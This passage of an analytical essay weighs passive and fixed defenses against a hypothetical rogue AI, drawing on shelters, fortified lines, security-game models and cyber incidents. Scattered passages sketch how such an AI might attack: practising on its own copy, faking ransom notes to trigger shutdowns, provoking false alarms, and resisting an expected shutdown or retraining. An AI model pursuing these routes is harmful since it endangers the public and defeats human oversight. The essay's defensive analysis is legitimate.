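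The other objection was that shelters made war more likely. Leaders who expect their people to survive might take more risks, and an enemy might see a shelter program as preparation for striking first. One supporter quoted in Time gave the critics some support by saying that the program showed the will "to face up to thermonuclear warfare". Kennedy, however, told Congress that only the threat of retaliation could deter a nuclear attack, and that shelters were insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident.

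The government's numbers support Kennedy's reply. Even under the most expensive program in the table, 49 million Americans would die, too many for the shelters to tempt a president into war. An enemy might have worried more about shelters combined with a good missile defense, but the United States had neither.

### Why the duty survived

Fear of attack doesn't explain the difference. The Soviet Union had far more reason to target the United States than neutral Switzerland. Yet even in the first budget after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Congress gave Kennedy only about a third of what he requested for civil defense. Fear better explains Finland's shelters, since Finland had fought off a Soviet invasion and shares a long border with Russia. But Switzerland kept building shelters after the Cold War, when few people there expected an attack.

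The yearly vote mattered more. Congress had to approve American civil defense every year, whereas the Swiss duty to build shelters stayed in force until somebody repealed it. Switzerland considered repealing it in 2010, but in 2012 only narrowed it to larger buildings in areas with too few shelter places.

The duty also raised much more money. According to a 1984 communiqué cited by Swissinfo, the Swiss spent half a billion francs a year on shelters, or about 77 francs per resident. American civil defense received about 55 cents per resident a year in the 1960s. Even after adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate, the Swiss spent over ten times as much per resident.

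Part of the Swiss system does depend on the yearly budget and, like the American program, is short of money. The federal government pays to renew the command posts and other protected sites for emergency services. About 200 of these need renewal at 1.1 million francs each, or 220 million over 15 years. The current budget of 9 million a year would provide only 135 million over that period.

Funding from fees can also fall short. At the end of 2022, the Swiss cantons held 880 million francs in fees, only about 98 francs for each of the country's nine million shelter places. Many cantons had charged less than the law allowed, and some had spent part of the money on other things.

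Trust is harder to assess. Swiss authorities plan a place for every resident, so nobody has to compete for one. Private shelters in the United States did create competition, and in 1961 Americans argued in public about whether a family could shoot neighbors who tried to force their way in. People in Switzerland and Finland may also have accepted compulsory shelters because they already trusted the state and wanted shelters. When Governor Nelson Rockefeller proposed compulsory fallout shelters in New York in 1960, the state's legislators would not pass the proposal. A government that wants to copy the Swiss law may therefore have the most difficulty getting it passed.

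Switzerland is a good counterexample to Yudkowsky's doubt that societies build defenses before a disaster. Although no enemy had bombed it on a large scale, it spent decades building shelters to protect everyone from a nuclear attack that never came. However, the Swiss had seen what happened to Hiroshima and to German cities across the border, while nobody has seen a rogue AI do comparable damage.

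### Starting late

A duty that applies only to new buildings takes effect slowly. If 1.5 percent of a country's homes are new each year, it takes 33 years to reach half of them. BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), the Swiss shelter strategy, says the network took decades to build and could hardly be built from scratch today. A building code that required clean-air equipment would also take effect slowly. It could durably fund protection against a pandemic in 2060, but would do little against one in 2030 unless it also covered existing buildings.

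The new Swiss rules speed things up slightly. The duty to build or pay now covers extensions and conversions that add living space, and towns have to put bunks and dry toilets in public shelters that lack them. The strategy also addresses a gap the 1960s planners left, which is that 29 percent of residents commute to another town on working days, away from their assigned shelter. Switzerland plans simpler refuges for them in places such as stations, garages and tunnels. These would protect against blast and debris but not gas.

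Germany stopped maintaining its public shelters in 2007 and now has to start almost from nothing. Walsroder Zeitung's *Bis 2029 zivilschutzfähig?* reported in July 2026 that it had no usable ones. In September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Keine neuen Bunker* (2026), the interior minister called bunkers outdated and said he planned no new ones. On December 4, Walsroder Zeitung's *Nationales Schutzraumkonzept* reported that the federal and state interior ministers had agreed, after more than two years, on a plan to protect people from drones and missiles. Without new bunkers, Germany will have to rely on existing structures, as Kennedy did. That is the right choice for a country that needs shelters quickly, provided that the money for doors, supplies and inspections doesn't depend on a new vote every year.

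## What happens when the attacker can study a fixed defense?

A concrete shelter lasts 80 years or more, so an enemy has decades to study it. An adaptive attacker examines a defense and changes its method accordingly. Recent machine learning studies have found that defenses that stop a fixed set of known attacks often fail once testers adapt their attacks. Armies have faced this problem for much longer, with fortified lines that stay in one place while the enemy looks for a way past them.

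### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line, mostly between 1929 and 1939, along roughly 450 kilometers of its frontier between Switzerland and Luxembourg. It cost around 3 billion francs and included more than 100 kilometers of tunnels.

France had about 40 million people and Germany 70 million, so the planners of the Maginot Line wanted concrete to save soldiers. They expected the forts to stop a surprise attack, protect the industry of Lorraine and hold for about three weeks while the army mobilized, but not to make France invulnerable. They also wanted to make a frontal attack so unattractive that the Germans would go around the line through Belgium, where the French planned to fight them.

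The Germans did go around the line, but not where the French were waiting. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, planned to advance into Belgium and left the front weak near the Ardennes, a hilly forest just beyond the end of the main forts. He thought an army would cross it so slowly that he could bring up reserves in time. The Germans had first planned to attack elsewhere, but changed course after the Allies learned of the plan in January 1940. They attacked on May 10, keeping a decoy force opposite the line, and within five days they were well into France. By May 24 they were near Dunkirk and had encircled much of the Allied army.

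The main forts largely held. In May the Germans took the small fort of La Ferté after a four-day assault that killed all 107 of its crew. In June they broke through in several places as the French field troops withdrew, and captured four more small forts, but they took none of the major ones. When France signed the armistice on June 22, many fort commanders were ready to fight on.

Historians disagree about how much to blame the Maginot Line for France's defeat in 1940. J. E. and H. W. Kaufmann argue that it did its job by giving the army time to mobilize and concentrate its best troops on the Belgian border. Clayton Donnell agrees that it achieved its main purpose but thinks it gave the French public a false sense of security. Julian Jackson rejects the common charge that it made the army complacent. Marc Romanych and Martin Rupp blame poor decisions, since about a fifth of France's field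 divisions stayed idle along the line. They think those divisions might have blunted the German advance if Gamelin had moved them north.

The evidence mostly supports those who blame how France used its field army. By one count, France kept 36 divisions in Alsace and Lorraine against 19 German ones, even though the Maginot Line was meant to reduce the number of soldiers needed there. That was the commanders' choice rather than a flaw in the fortifications. Gamelin's worst mistake was relying on the Ardennes forest to delay the Germans until his reserves arrived, but the Germans got through first.

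### The Bar-Lev Line

Israel made a similar mistake at the Suez Canal, where it overestimated how long its defenses would delay an attack. After capturing the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, it built the Bar-Lev Line along the eastern bank, behind a sand wall that HistoryNet describes as more than 60 feet high. Israeli planners reportedly expected the Egyptians to need at least a day to cut through the sand and bridge the canal, which would give Israel time to bring up tanks.

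The Egyptians discovered that they could wash the sand away. According to *Bar Lev Line*, powerful pumps cut the time to make a breach to two hours. Egyptian troops rehearsed the crossing at least 35 times, using full-scale copies of the Israeli positions. On October 6, 1973, they attacked the thinly held line and opened 81 gaps on the first day. By midnight, 80,000 soldiers had crossed, according to Country Studies. Losing the line did not lead to Israel's defeat, because Israel later counterattacked and crossed the canal itself.

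The foreword to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* notes that armies are often more willing to reform after a costly defeat than after a decisive victory, which may explain why the Egyptians had studied harder. Egypt had lost badly in 1967, when Israel destroyed its unsheltered aircraft on the ground. After that victory, Israel had less reason to doubt a plan that nobody had yet tested.

### The Gaza barrier

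In December 2021 Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip that took four years and cost $1.1 billion, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel completes reality changing Gaza security barrier* (2021). Its main purpose was to stop Hamas from tunneling into Israel, as it had in the 2014 war. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports that only 122 million of an estimated 5 billion shekels, or about 2.4 percent, went into the fence above ground. A senior officer told N12 that the fence was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes.

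The underground wall seems to have worked. Israel's defense ministry says the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones. But Hamas responded by planning to cross above ground. On October 7, 2023, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel, most of them through 114 gaps in the fence, according to the army's findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed more than 1,160 people that day.

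Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's regional command had assumed that, at worst, about 70 attackers would cross at two places. A barrier that delays attackers by 15 minutes is useful only if soldiers can arrive in that time, but the inquiry he describes also found that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops along the border.

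Israel had several chances to notice the weakness. Its intelligence service had obtained Hamas's attack plan by 2022. N12 found that in the weeks before the attack, Hamas tested explosives on the fence and destroyed an important beam without provoking a response. A former adviser on tunnel warfare had suggested an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and look for ways through, but he doesn't think it took place.

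The ministry replied that the fence met its requirements, which were to stop infiltration, not a mass attack with explosives. That may well be true, but it means Hamas got through with an attack the requirements didn't cover. As Israel spent more money on stopping tunnels, Hamas had more reason to try something else.

### The Russian lines of 2023

Fixed defenses can also succeed against an attacker who has studied them for months. After losing territory in 2022, Russia built three belts of fortifications across southern Ukraine, 10 to 20 kilometers apart. *Blocked and Bloodied* (Bajc, 2025) estimates that in its 2023 offensive, Ukraine advanced about 20 kilometers on its main route between June and November and lost 518 vehicles.

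CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* compares how fast Ukrainian forces advanced against different kinds of defense:

| Offensive | Russian defenses | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv, 2022 | Hasty | 7.5 km |
| Kherson, 2022 | Prepared, with limited time and resources | 590 m |
| Southern front, June–August 2023 | Extensively fortified | 90 m |

The fortifications explain only part of the difference. Kofman (2024) points out in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* that some Russian units at Kharkiv were at only 25 to 40 percent strength. In 2023 Russia had enough soldiers to hold the front, rotate tired battalions and keep reserves. Ukraine attacked where Russia expected it to, with many inexperienced units, too little mine-clearing equipment and no control of the air.

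Kofman thinks Ukraine was also wrong to split its forces among three fronts. CSIS disagrees, arguing that Russia would have moved its own troops to meet a single concentrated attack. If CSIS is right, the Russian defense was strong partly because it wasn't entirely fixed.

The Russians also kept altering their obstacles. They deepened some minefields from 120 to 500 meters and laid new mines in lanes the Ukrainians had cleared. They flew drones over their own positions to see what the Ukrainians could see, then fixed the camouflage. This was close to the exercise the Israeli adviser had proposed for Gaza. The big trench lines stood out in satellite images, but Ukrainian and Western planners underestimated the concealed positions in front of them.

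Ukraine also had no easy way around the defenses. Its main alternative in the south was to cross the Dnipro River against more fortifications, and CSIS considers river assaults among the hardest operations an army can attempt. Russia still took heavy losses, and Kofman criticizes its commanders for repeatedly counterattacking to regain lost ground when they could have fallen back to the trenches behind them.

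A fixed defense therefore works better when the attacker's alternatives are difficult, somebody is ready to respond when an obstacle fails, and the defenders keep testing and changing what they have built. A rogue AI may find it easier to prepare in secret than the Egyptian army did. If it wants to attack a widely used program, it can practice on its own copy as often as it likes, and the defenders will see nothing until the real attack.

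### Why the attacker gets to choose

People who build a defense in advance have to commit first, so the attacker can study it and pick the easiest target. In *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) plan where to station interceptors on the assumption that the enemy will know their positions before it fires.

Such shifts happen outside war too. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (2012) gives the example of airport metal detectors, which led terrorists to switch from hijacking planes to kidnapping.

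The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget against an enemy who chooses in this way. In the simplest version of the model in Powell (2007), *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, money spent on one site has no effect on any other. The attacker's expected gain at a site is

chance that the attack succeeds × value of the site to the attacker.

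Spending on the site lowers the first number. The attacker strikes wherever the product is highest, so the defender should make that highest product as low as possible. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that this is still the right approach when the two sides value the sites differently.

Suppose a country has $60 million to protect its power, water and phone networks. With no protection, an attacker could expect to do 100 points of damage to power, 60 to water and 30 to phones. Each million dollars spent on a network lowers the expected damage to it by one point.

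| Spending | Power | Water | Phones | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| $20 million on each | 80 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| All $60 million on power | 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| $50 million on power, $10 million on water | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The last plan is best because it makes power and water equally attractive. If the country moved a million dollars from either one to the other, the attacker would choose the one that lost money and do 51 points of damage. Phones get nothing because they are the least attractive target even without protection. The defender should equalize the attacker's expected gain, not the amount of money or concrete at each site.

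Suppose there is a fourth target, worth 90 points, that the planners never thought of. They spend nothing on it, and the attacker chooses it. The country has spent $60 million to reduce the damage from the worst attack from 100 points to 90. If the planners had known about the fourth target, they could have spent $35 million on power and $25 million on the new target, and the worst attack would have done 65 points of damage. Spending more on the three known networks would not have helped. Demski makes this point about a superior AI, which may find a route that nobody listed.

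Powell also considers defenses that protect every site at once, such as border controls and intelligence. If the country could spend its $60 million on a measure that cut the damage from any attack by 30 percent, the worst attack would do 70 points of damage, whether or not the planners knew about the fourth target. That is worse than the 50 points they could achieve if their list of three targets was complete, but better than the 90 they would face if it wasn't. So the less defenders trust their list, the more attractive general measures such as clean air and software sandboxes become.

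Defenders who are unsure what the attacker wants can also spread their money more widely. *Choosing what to protect* describes one model in which such a defender protects every known target, though in other models the defender leaves some unprotected. Under either approach, the defender can't assign money to a target that nobody has identified.

Protecting a weak site can also reveal that it is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) considers a defender who knows that a site is weak when the attacker does not. Extra guards make an attack less damaging, but they may also draw the attacker's attention to the site. A power company would reveal less by replacing the same faulty part everywhere than by suddenly fortifying one substation.

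### Ten routes at 5 percent

Powell's attacker chooses one site, but a rogue AI with many copies could try several routes. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, and defenders have reduced the AI's chance of success on each to 5 percent. If it tries all ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

| Situation | Chance that at least one route works |
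|---|---|
| Ten routes at 5% | 40% |
| Defenders halve the chance on every route | 22% |
| Defenders close five of the ten routes completely | 23% |
| Ten routes at 5%, and an unforeseen one at 50% | 70% |

To bring the total down to 5 percent, the defenders would have to reduce each of the ten to about 0.5 percent. Even if they closed all ten, the unforeseen route would still give the attacker a 50 percent chance.

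The result holds only if the routes are independent. If all ten attacks need the same stolen password, changing that password stops them all, and the attacker's overall chance is much closer to 5 percent. If the attacker learns something useful from each failure, its later attempts may each have more than a 5 percent chance of success.

### The single domain claim

Otto and SammyDMartin argue that an attacker who wins in one sufficient domain defeats the whole defense, which they call the "single domain theorem." Perfect software, for example, would not help people who had no protection against an engineered pandemic.

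The theorem is true almost by definition, because "sufficient" already means that the attacker needs nothing else. It is harder to say which domains are sufficient. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone might be, but a blackout like Ukraine's in 2015 would not be, since engineers restored the power by hand. If an AI had to hack a laboratory, make a pathogen, spread it and then keep its own data centers running, defenders could defeat that plan by stopping any one step.

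Otto and SammyDMartin themselves favor layered defense, in which each layer covers some of the holes in the others. Suppose an attacker tries ten domains, each protected by three independent layers, and has a 20 percent chance of getting through each layer. Its chance of winning in any one domain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, and its chance of winning in at least one of the ten is about 8 percent. With only one layer per domain, that second figure would be about 89 percent. Layers therefore help a great deal, even though the attacker still needs to win in only one domain.

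But real layers often aren't independent. In Gaza, confidence in the barrier led the army to station fewer soldiers behind it, so strengthening one layer weakened another. If all ten domains lost one of their three layers this way, the attacker's chance would rise from 8 to 34 percent. A power company might make the same mistake by trusting its new firewall so much that it dismisses the crews who can run substations by hand.

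Each failed attempt may also expose the attacker. Suppose the AI tries the ten 5 percent routes one after another, and after each failure defenders have a 30 percent chance of finding it and shutting it down. Its overall chance of success falls from 40 percent to about 15 percent. Good detection can therefore protect even a route nobody foresaw, if the attacker fails on another route first.

That protection disappears if the AI attacks along all ten routes at once, as Hamas did when it broke through the fence at 114 places. It also depends on defenders recognizing a failed attempt and acting on it, which the Israeli army did not do when Hamas tested its explosives.

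Some attackers avoid risks even when taking them would bring better results on average. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe) cites terrorist groups as an example and argues that defenders should plan for this. A rogue AI might be similarly cautious if it could safely wait for a better opportunity, but not if it expected its developer to replace it soon.

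## Which passive defenses still need fast decisions?

The Russian fortifications of 2023 held partly because soldiers kept laying new mines and moving up reserves. Many defenses that count as passive also depend on people to act. Someone has to install the patch, release the drug or sound the siren before it can protect anyone.

The table applies the four tests to the main advance defenses: whether each works without detection, identification of the attacker, authorization or action. Times not taken from a case are rough estimates.

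| Defense | Needs during the attack | Decision that remains | Who makes it | Usual time | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe program, verified sandbox, float switch, one-way data link, air filter that always runs | Nothing | None | Nobody | None | It still works |
| Security patch | Detection of the flaw, authorization, action | Whether to install it now | System's owner | Days to three months | The flaw stays open |
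| Firewall or access list | All four, if it must block a new attacker | What to block | Network staff | Minutes to hours | The attacker keeps getting in |
| Website certificates | Detection, authorization, action | Which to withdraw | Issuer, browser makers | 41 days for one false certificate in 2011 | Browsers trust an impostor |
| Isolating a control network | Detection, authorization, action | Whether to disconnect | Operator | About an hour at Colonial Pipeline | Malware may reach the controls |
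| Manual power restoration | Detection, authorization, action | Where to send crews | Power company | 1 to 6 hours in Ukraine | The blackout continues |
| Respirators | Detection, authorization, action | When to wear them | Governments, then each wearer | About ten weeks for masks in the US in 2020 | They stay in the cupboard |
| Medical stockpile | Detection, authorization, action | Who gets what | Governors, HHS | Days | Hospitals run out |
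| Prototype vaccine | Detection, authorization, action | Design, approval, allocation | Developers, regulators, health officials | 100 days at best | Nobody gets a dose |
| Bomb shelter | Detection, authorization, action | When to warn people | Government | Minutes for a missile, days to clear a cellar | People are caught outside |

Of these defenses, only blocking a new attacker requires knowing who is attacking. This is an advantage, because the officials in RAND's exercise could not settle on a response without knowing who was responsible. But most of these defenses still need somebody to notice the danger, approve a response and carry it out.

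### Installing an urgent patch

In October 2026, two serious flaws came to light in PHP, the language behind most websites. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that they caused worldwide alarm on October 20. A week later, owners had patched over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the open internet. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline while they dealt with the problem. Millions of other sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them.

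Six days after the first alarm, CISA added the flaws to its catalog of vulnerabilities under attack and gave federal agencies three days, until October 29, to install the patch. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a Firefox fix into a working attack.

The people who waited had some reason to. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then retracted the reports. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, describes growing criticism of the security community over earlier warnings that had been slow to come true. An owner who took a shop offline on October 20 lost a week of sales to avoid an attack that may not have been possible yet.

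### Withdrawing a certificate

A browser checks that a website is genuine by examining its certificate, a digital document from a company the browser trusts. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of those companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued at least 531 false certificates. The date comes from *Black Tulip*, the official investigation by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012).

| Date in 2011 | Event |
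|---|---|
| June 17 | The intruder enters DigiNotar's network |
| July 10 | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| July 19 | Staff repair a broken routine test, which reveals false certificates, and they revoke the ones they find |
| August 28 | A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning that the Chrome browser has shown him |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes a false Google certificate it had missed |
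| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| September 28 | DigiNotar's last government certificates become invalid |

DigiNotar acted immediately in July, but on incomplete information. For weeks afterwards, attackers used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Faster approval would not have helped these users, because nobody at DigiNotar knew the certificate existed.

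In September everybody knew about the compromise, and the delay came from the disruption that acting would cause. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, and CIO reports a minister's warning that withdrawing them all at once could block automatic communication between computers. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) explains that Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. Even where Microsoft had already acted, some computers kept using a saved list of trusted companies for up to seven days, according to Microsoft's *Protecting yourself from attacks that leverage fraudulent DigiNotar digital certificates* (2011).

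Chrome did better because Google had built in an extra check on certificates for its own sites, which blocked the false one automatically. DigiNotar could have had a broader automatic defense. Browsers can ask the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and until September 1 DigiNotar's server approved any certificate that nobody had revoked. It then approved only those on a list of known good ones. If it had always done this, most of the false certificates would probably have failed from the start in browsers that asked. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn, however, that the intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones.

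### Changing an access list

An access list tells a network device which traffic to let through. Staff can change one in seconds, and a mistake takes effect just as fast. On July 8, 2022, staff at the Canadian phone company Rogers removed an access list, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the network's core within minutes. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers networks for resiliency and reliability* (2024) reports that the 26-hour outage cut off service to more than 12 million customers. Emergency calls also failed. A preset limit on how much routing data the core routers accepted could have prevented the crash, according to a passage quoted in iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024).

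Unlike Rogers, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, caused an outage while trying to prevent an attack. On December 5, 2025, its engineers were adjusting its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites. Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare's own goal* (2025) describes how they also switched off an internal testing tool. That change went to the whole network at once and triggered an old bug. TechInformed reports that the outage affected about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Blocking a critical flaw may justify an outage of that size, but a gradual rollout would probably have made it much smaller.

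### Disconnecting a network

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown shows how fast people can act when they already have permission. According to the company's chief executive in Blount (2021), *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer just before 5:00 on the morning of May 7, 2021, and told the control room. The supervisor ordered a halt, staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. Nobody had to call headquarters, because every employee has "stop work authority" if they think the system is unsafe.

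The intruder had first logged in on April 29, according to Utility Dive, so detection took eight days, while the response took about an hour. The pipeline did not restart until the evening of May 12. It carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and the House Oversight Committee (2021) noted that gasoline prices rose to their highest in six and a half years.

Blount defends the shutdown by saying that staff didn't know how far the attack had spread. Shutting down is a reasonable response to criminals who want money. But an attacker who wanted to cut off the fuel would have needed only to put a convincing ransom note on an office computer, and the company would have shut down the pipeline itself. A rogue AI that had studied Colonial's rules could do this to many companies at once.

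### Removing the human decision

To gain speed, the American security company CrowdStrike did not let customers delay some updates to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", the data that specifies what Falcon looks for, was not rolled out gradually, and customers could not delay it. CrowdStrike relied on earlier tests and an automatic check to catch errors in it.

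At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that had passed the check because of a bug in the check. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many belonged to companies that run essential services. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

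CrowdStrike has since begun releasing this content in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the other 99 percent would have received new protection an hour later. That delay is worth accepting against most human attackers, but it might not be against an AI that can attack every machine within the hour. Even then, the harm from one such hour a year would have to be weighed against the harm that faulty ordinary updates could do without staging.

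Even patches that people have approved can cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a string of failures in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) later had outages too. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert caused the NSA's outage by leaving some systems unable to "come back up".

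No one has shown that the other outages had the same cause. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks also blamed patches that fixed flaws found by AI, but a week later the Associated Press connected only the NSA's outage to such patches. One confirmed case shows that a rushed patch can cause an outage, but not how often rushed patches fail.

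### Emergencies, vaccines and warnings

Public health decisions usually take longer than these, partly because they need agreement between people with different interests. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8. Its advisers on COVID-19 disagreed at their first meeting in January 2020, and the declaration came a week later. If infections double every five days, a week's delay means 2.6 times as many infections when the response begins.

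Health officials also have to choose which strain a vaccine should target. For influenza, the WHO recommends strains in February for the following northern winter, because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine. In 2014 a changed strain spread after the choice, and that winter's vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu in the United States by only about 19 percent. Developers couldn't choose months ahead for an engineered virus, and they would have to choose again if the attacker released several variants.

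The allocation of supplies is easier to settle in advance. On December 1, 2020, ten days before the first US authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine, government advisers recommended that health workers and care home residents get the first doses. But a rule that ignores where the outbreak is can waste supplies, as happened in 2020 when officials divided the national stockpile's masks by population.

Shelters allow the least time for a decision. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, and officials spend five minutes confirming that it is real and another five deciding to sound the sirens, people have ten minutes left to reach a shelter. One that is 15 minutes' walk away is useless to them, however thick its walls are.

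Officials who skip the confirmation risk a false alarm. On January 13, 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no procedure for a false alert.

### Moving decisions earlier

Defenders can make some of these decisions before the attack, most simply through default settings. Chrome's certificate check and an always-on air filter work without anyone's attention. But if millions of machines have the same default built in, any mistake in it affects all of them.

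**Automatic triggers** act when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. They suit actions that are easy to undo, such as locking an account. They are less suited to shutting down a pipeline, because the Colonial Pipeline took 15 minutes to stop and five days to restart.

**Standing legal authority** removes the wait for permission. In June 2026, CISA gave federal agencies 3 to 60 days to fix flaws, partly because AI may shorten the time before attackers exploit them (CISA, 2026). The three-day deadline applies if attackers are known to use the flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control of a publicly exposed machine. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls this deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that agencies have until December 7 to adopt the timetable. Under the guidance summarized in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive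 on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies are also asked to assess the most urgent flaws within two hours and patch them within a day. However, both periods start only when CISA lists a flaw, so a slow listing delays the assessment and the patch.

**Rehearsing a plan** saves the time people would otherwise spend working out what to do. It also reveals mistakes, as the Sonnenberg exercise did when the bunks got stuck. Hawaii's false alarm began as a rehearsal, so a plan also needs a quick way to call off a mistaken response.

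### When most alarms are false

All these methods trade off delay against false alarms, and the tradeoff is worse than it looks because real attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 water companies each install a sensor that disconnects their control network for a day when it detects an attack. Each sensor catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If there is one real attack a year across all the companies, the sensors will disconnect networks by mistake about 365 times that year.

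The sensors check 365,000 company-days a year, so they raise about 365 false alarms and one true one. A rule is worth having if

harm prevented per year > number of alarms per year × cost of each alarm.

If a day's disconnection costs $1 million, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Harm an attack must do to justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
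| One sensor disconnects for a day | 365 | 0.3% | $370 million |
| One sensor disconnects, and a person ends false alarms within an hour | 365 | 0.3% | $16 million |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 0.4 | 73% | $1.4 million |

Under the second rule, the machine acts and a person reviews the action afterwards, so oversight no longer delays the defense. This works only if being disconnected for an hour does much less harm than being disconnected for a day. The third rule looks even better, though one faulty update might set off both sensors. If all 1,000 companies buy their sensors from the same supplier, that update could disconnect every company on the same day.

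An adaptive attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. These could make the companies shut themselves down, or, if repeated, tire the staff until they switched off the sensors. The companies could require a person to approve each disconnection, but that would bring back the delay they were trying to remove.

### From passive to passive in name only

Ranked by how much they depend on decisions during an attack, the defenses run roughly as follows:

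1. **No decision.** Memory-safe programs, verified boundaries, float switches, one-way links and air filters that always run. A broad vaccine that people had received beforehand would belong here too, if one existed.
2. **A decision that defaults can mostly make.** Patches that install themselves in stages, and certificate checks like Chrome's. People are needed when the default fails.
3. **A quick decision by one organization.** Isolating a control network, blocking a new attacker or running substations by hand. Trained staff with permission can do these in minutes or hours, but mistakes are expensive.
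4. **A public decision that many people must follow.** Respirators, stockpiled drugs and bomb shelters. The equipment is ready, but it is useless if the warning comes late or people ignore it.
5. **Passive in name only.** Vaccines that developers still have to adapt and test, and evacuation plans like the American "crisis relocation" of the 1970s. Most of the defense doesn't exist until somebody has made several correct decisions in a row.

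Owners can sometimes move a defense up this list without buying anything new, for example by leaving an air cleaner running.

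## Can a strong defense deter an AI that punishment cannot?

Memory-safe programs and always-on air filters work without human decisions during an attack. They may also deter an attack, because an AI that expects to fail may not try. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called this deterrence by denial, and a locked door deters burglars in the same way. Deterrence by punishment, such as a prison sentence, threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards but leaves the target as easy to attack as before. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) proposed criteria for balancing preparations to deter an attack against preparations to withstand one.

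In 2018 Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, reviewed the research on what makes deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial work. Punishment works only if the attacker believes the defender will carry out the threat, and attackers may doubt this because retaliation is dangerous for the defender too. During the Cold War, people kept asking whether the United States would really sacrifice New York for Paris. Denial is usually more reliable because the defending troops are already in the attacker's path, and they can deter an attack even if they couldn't defeat it. American forces in Europe could not have stopped a full Soviet invasion, but they ruled out a quick and easy one. They also deterred partly because fighting them risked nuclear war, so their presence combined denial with punishment.

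### Why punishment may fail

Governments punish people by taking away their money or freedom, and punish other states with sanctions or bombs. A rogue AI may have no body, territory or legal property to threaten. If it runs as a thousand copies, deleting one does it little harm. People would also have to know which AI to punish, and the officials in RAND's exercise did not. *Beyond deterrence* points out that denial, which deters attackers by making their attacks likely to fail, depends less on identifying the attacker.

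Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to shut it down or retrain it. Further penalties therefore add almost no deterrence, just as a longer prison sentence would do little to deter a criminal who already faces execution.

### When an attack is worth the risk

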